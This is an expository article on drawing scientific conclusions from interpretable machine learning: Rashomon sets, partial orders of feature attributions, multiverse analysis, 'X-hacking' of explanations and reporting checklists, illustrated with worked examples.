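"Variable A is important for outcome Y" can mean that one fitted model relies on A, that every good model in some class relies on A, that A carries information about Y in the population, or that changing A would change Y. Each claim needs different evidence. Suppose an analyst in the two-predictor example has fitted only ŷ = x1.

| Claim | Answer in the example | Evidence needed |
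|---|---|---|
| The fitted model relies on x1 | Yes, its reliance is 2.9 | The model and some test cases |
| Every good linear model relies on x1 | No, reliance ranges from 1.0 to 2.9 at a tolerance of 0.025 | A search of the whole class |
| x1 carries information about y that x2 lacks | Yes, but little: without x1, the lowest possible loss rises from 1.000 to 1.024 | An estimate of a stated quantity, with its uncertainty |
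| Changing x1 would change y | These data can't show it | An experiment or causal assumptions |

One fitted model is enough to support a claim about that model. It can also disprove a claim about all good models. For example, if ŷ = x2 is accurate enough to count as good, then not all good models rely on x1. But one model can't prove a claim about all good models, because that requires a complete list of them or an importance interval that covers them all. Without causal assumptions, fitting more models to the same observational data doesn't help support a claim about mechanism. A single model can be good for answering some questions about the population and bad for answering others.

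### From a model to the population

*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes auditing a model from using it to learn about the world. An auditor may want to know how a model treats impossible cases, such as pregnant men, whereas a scientist needs an interpretation that estimates a stated property of the data distribution, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

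They set out five steps, using a hypothetical researcher who wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills in Portuguese schools:

1. State the question as a property of the data. Here it is the average maths grade of students with a given Portuguese grade.
2. Check that a perfect predictor could answer it. A perfect predictor would give the average maths grade for any combination of recorded features, so averaging its predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade would give the answer.
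3. Define a calculation that turns any model into an answer, and that gives nearly the right answer for a nearly perfect model.
4. Estimate the result from the available cases.
5. Measure the uncertainty that comes from the imperfect model and from the limited number of cases.

The researcher's neural network had a mean squared error of 8.9 on test data, compared with 16.0 for a linear equation that used only the Portuguese grade. Its average predictions rose with the Portuguese grade mainly between 8 and 17 on a 20-point scale. Few students had grades outside that range, and the confidence intervals there were wide, mostly because of uncertainty about the model.

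How much multiplicity matters depends on the question. Suppose an analyst in the two-predictor example wants the average of y among cases with a given x1. The correct answer is 0.975·x1. The model ŷ = x1 gives x1, and the model ŷ = x2 gives 0.95·x1, because x2 averages 0.95·x1 in those cases. The answers are almost the same even though the models share no variable. This holds generally with squared error, because the answer's mean squared error can't exceed the gap between the model's expected loss and that of the best possible predictor. If the analyst instead asks how much the prediction changes when x1 rises by one unit and x2 stays fixed, the first model gives 1 and the second gives 0.

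The question with the stable answer is also less specific, because the average of y would still rise by 0.95 for each unit of x1 even if only x2 affected y.

Freiesleben and colleagues refit the model on resampled data to measure uncertainty about it. The resulting intervals are valid only if the learning algorithm is right on average over training sets, which they acknowledge nobody can test. A strong penalty, for instance, shrinks the estimated relationship in every refit, so the intervals can be narrow around a value that is too small. Even a correct estimate describes an association, not a causal effect, so a model trained to predict grades generally can't be used to determine whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve maths grades.

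### Asserting only what all good models agree on

The strictest response to multiplicity is to report only what holds in every good model. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) apply this rule to the feature attributions for a single prediction. They report the direction of a feature's effect only if its attribution has the same sign in every good model, and they rank one such feature above another only if its attribution is at least as large in every good model.

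In one example, three linear models are equally accurate and a person is one unit above average on each of four features, so each feature's attribution equals its weight in the model.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |

The sign of D differs between models, so the method drops it. A and B both exceed C in every model, but Model 2 reverses the order of A and B, so the result is a partial order that leaves those two unranked against each other. Averaging the three models would have put A first. One model alone would support ten statements (four signs and six comparisons). The method keeps five of them, three for the signs of A, B and C and two for the comparisons of A and B with C.

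A majority vote among models could produce contradictory rankings. If three models rank the features A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Keeping only the orderings on which all models agree prevents such a loop. Laberge and colleagues also argue that if even one model in 1,000 contradicts a claim, the claim is in doubt, because that model met the same standard of accuracy as the rest. In a simulation with two equally important features, four of their five networks ranked one above the other, and the network that did not was the second most accurate.

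For linear and additive models, the method finds the exact smallest and largest attributions from the ellipsoid of weights whose loss is within the tolerance. In the two-predictor example with an input of (1, 1), both attributions are positive in every model within 0.02 of the lowest loss. The two predictors cannot be ranked at any tolerance above zero, because their true weights are equal. At a tolerance of 0.025, the signs are also uncertain.

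### How many statements survive?

Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 decision trees on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then considered every random forest that averages at least 798 of these trees. All these forests have error rates of at most 17%, about three percentage points above the best, and they all agree on 54% of the possible statements. Good models in general would probably agree on fewer, since any two of these forests share at least 596 trees.

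The same limitation applies to the paper's result for a woman whose predicted chance of a high income was low. None of the forests in the set gave her gender much weight, and the paper suggests that a company could cite this in court. But forests outside the set might rely on gender more, and even those in the set could use it indirectly, because the data also record whether someone is a husband or a wife.

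Another test compared the COMPAS risk scores of a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, who scored 6 out of 10, and a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences, who scored 3. In the best-fitting model, race helped explain the gap. Among models with a loss up to 2% higher, some gave race the opposite sign, while age remained the largest factor in all of them. These models used seven features and the COMPAS formula uses 137, so the result doesn't establish how COMPAS itself treats race.

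Models that agree can still all be wrong. For a house that sold for $466,000, all the good models ranked the house's quality as the most important feature, but their predictions ranged from $350,000 to $415,000, at least $51,000 too low. The team had also removed one feature from each highly correlated pair before fitting, which probably prevented much of the disagreement. They set the tolerance partly by plotting how many statements still held at each level, so the results influenced which models counted as good.

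### Choosing one model for stated reasons

Rudin and colleagues recommend finding the whole Rashomon set and letting people choose from it. In their experience, users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they are shown, because they can see its flaws. A user might want a model with few variables, or one in which predicted risk never falls as the number of prior offences rises. With a complete list, a simple search finds every good model that meets the condition. A program called TimberTrek lets users browse 1,365 good trees for the COMPAS data.

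Using an extra condition to choose among equally accurate models assumes that the condition is appropriate, and the chosen model's explanation will partly reflect it. If an analyst chooses ŷ = x1 because it uses only one variable, the finding that x2 doesn't matter comes from that preference. Publishing only the chosen model also hides ŷ = x2, which is just as simple and accurate.

### Reporting many analyses

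A multiverse analysis repeats a study under every combination of choices that the researchers consider defensible. With three ways to fill in missing values, four kinds of model and five penalty strengths, there are 60 analyses to report. Unlike a Rashomon set, a multiverse can vary how researchers prepare the data, and its analyses don't have to be equally accurate.

*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) explains that preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results, commits them to one combination of choices and so can't show whether other combinations would have given the same result. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) found that conclusions about which training algorithm works better depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. *Making Uncertainty Visible*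 (2026) reanalysed a study that used machine learning to classify text. The effects mostly kept their original direction, and the choice of classifier caused most of the variation in the estimates.

The analyses in a multiverse must estimate the same quantity. In the two-predictor example, a regression of y on x1 alone gives x1 a weight of 0.975, and adding x2 reduces it to 0.5. Both weights are correct, but they estimate different quantities, so a plot that mixed them would wrongly suggest that the analyses disagree. *Making Uncertainty Visible* separates its linear and logistic regressions for this reason.

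The share of analyses that support a finding is not the probability that the finding is true. A researcher can raise that share by adding similar options that all favour the finding, and all the analyses can be wrong if they omit the same important variable. *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis* (2024) warns that considering many models at once can also overwhelm and mislead people.

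### Choosing a conclusion

The freedom that Rudin and colleagues welcome also lets an analyst search for a model with a convenient explanation. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) tested how easy this is on 23 public datasets. For each, they fitted a random forest with default settings and identified its most important feature. They then looked for models at least as accurate in which that feature was not among the three most important.

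An ordinary automated tool, set to maximise only accuracy, ran for an hour on each dataset. For about a third of the datasets, it found no model that was both more accurate and gave the feature less importance. For a similar share, nearly every more accurate model gave the feature less importance. The team then built a search that aimed for both high accuracy and low importance for the feature. Within an hour, it found a suitable model for 15 of the 23 datasets, taking less than six minutes for 14 of them. On heart disease data, some models more accurate than the random forest reversed the apparent effect of height.

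In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could reverse a feature's attribution if other features carried the same information, but not if the feature's information was unique. They also ran 12-hour searches on 92 features from the real datasets and report that they could not manipulate 20 of them because they found no defensible model, meaning one at least as accurate as the random forest. Those searches may have failed only because they could not match the forest's accuracy on those datasets. Some of the changes in importance may also be noise from the explainer, which used only 50 background cases. The paper presents no evidence that researchers manipulate attributions this way in practice.

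Rudin and colleagues see an advantage in letting users apply knowledge they hadn't specified beforehand. This helps someone choosing a model to deploy, but it is a weakness in a scientific paper, because readers can't tell whether the analyst's reason for choosing the model came before or after the conclusion. The danger lies in publishing one model and withholding the rest, since critics who have the complete list can check whether another good model contradicts the published explanation.

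Sharma and colleagues propose that reviewers fit many models, plot a feature's importance in each, and see where the published importance falls. An extreme value would be a reason to ask how the analyst chose the model, but it wouldn't prove dishonesty. The plot depends on which models the reviewer tries. Sharma and colleagues also suggest preregistration, provided that the plan covers all the models and settings an automated search could use.

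### Does machine learning suit natural science?

In *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, Hogg and Villar (2024) question whether accuracy on held-out data is a high enough standard for science. Physicists mostly want to learn about things they can't observe directly, such as the interior of the Sun, and they expect a theory to fit with other well-supported theories. Edwin Hubble's discovery that the universe is expanding made it possible to predict the redshifts of other galaxies, but it mattered because of what it revealed about the universe's age and history. A neural network that predicted the redshifts equally well would not have been an important discovery.

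Some researchers recommend machine learning for parts of a project that nobody needs to understand. Cosmologists, for example, use it to remove the Milky Way's emissions from maps of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. If two networks recover the same background map, it doesn't matter that their internal features differ.

Hogg and Villar also argue that a flexible model of confounders (other influences that could be mistaken for the cause under study) makes a causal claim more cautious. If such a model can't account for an effect, the case for the proposed cause is stronger. But this caution can hide real effects. In the two-predictor example, suppose x2 is the confounder and the analyst first fits y using x2 alone, then relates the remainder to x1. This gives x1 a weight of about 0.05, although its true weight is 0.5.

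They consider other uses harmful. Astronomers sometimes train a model on a few carefully measured stars and use it to label millions more. As with explanations, averaging these labels reduces their random errors but not a bias they all share. Researchers also use emulators, which are fast models that imitate slow simulations. They are more likely to check an emulator's result against the full simulation when the result surprises them, so errors that produce the expected result tend to go unnoticed.

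### What papers have to report

Reporting standards require little of this evidence. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents a 32-item checklist for research that uses machine learning, agreed on by 19 researchers from several fields. Researchers are expected to explain how they selected the model they report and to give uncertainty estimates for its performance, but no item covers how much an explanation varies among good models. The guidance on model selection does mention that equally accurate models can make different predictions and differ in interpretability. The omission is partly because Kapoor and colleagues wrote the checklist for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim.

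A paper that draws conclusions from an explanation would need to add several things:

- which of the four claims it makes, and the exact quantity it estimates
- the class of models, the loss and the tolerance, and whether the authors set them before seeing any explanations
- how they searched for good models, how many they found, and why they chose the one they report
- the range of the result among those models, and the tolerance at which the conclusion fails
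- how much the result changes with the explainer's random sampling, the training seed and the data
- which correlated features they removed or grouped
- for a claim about mechanism, the experiment or causal assumptions behind it
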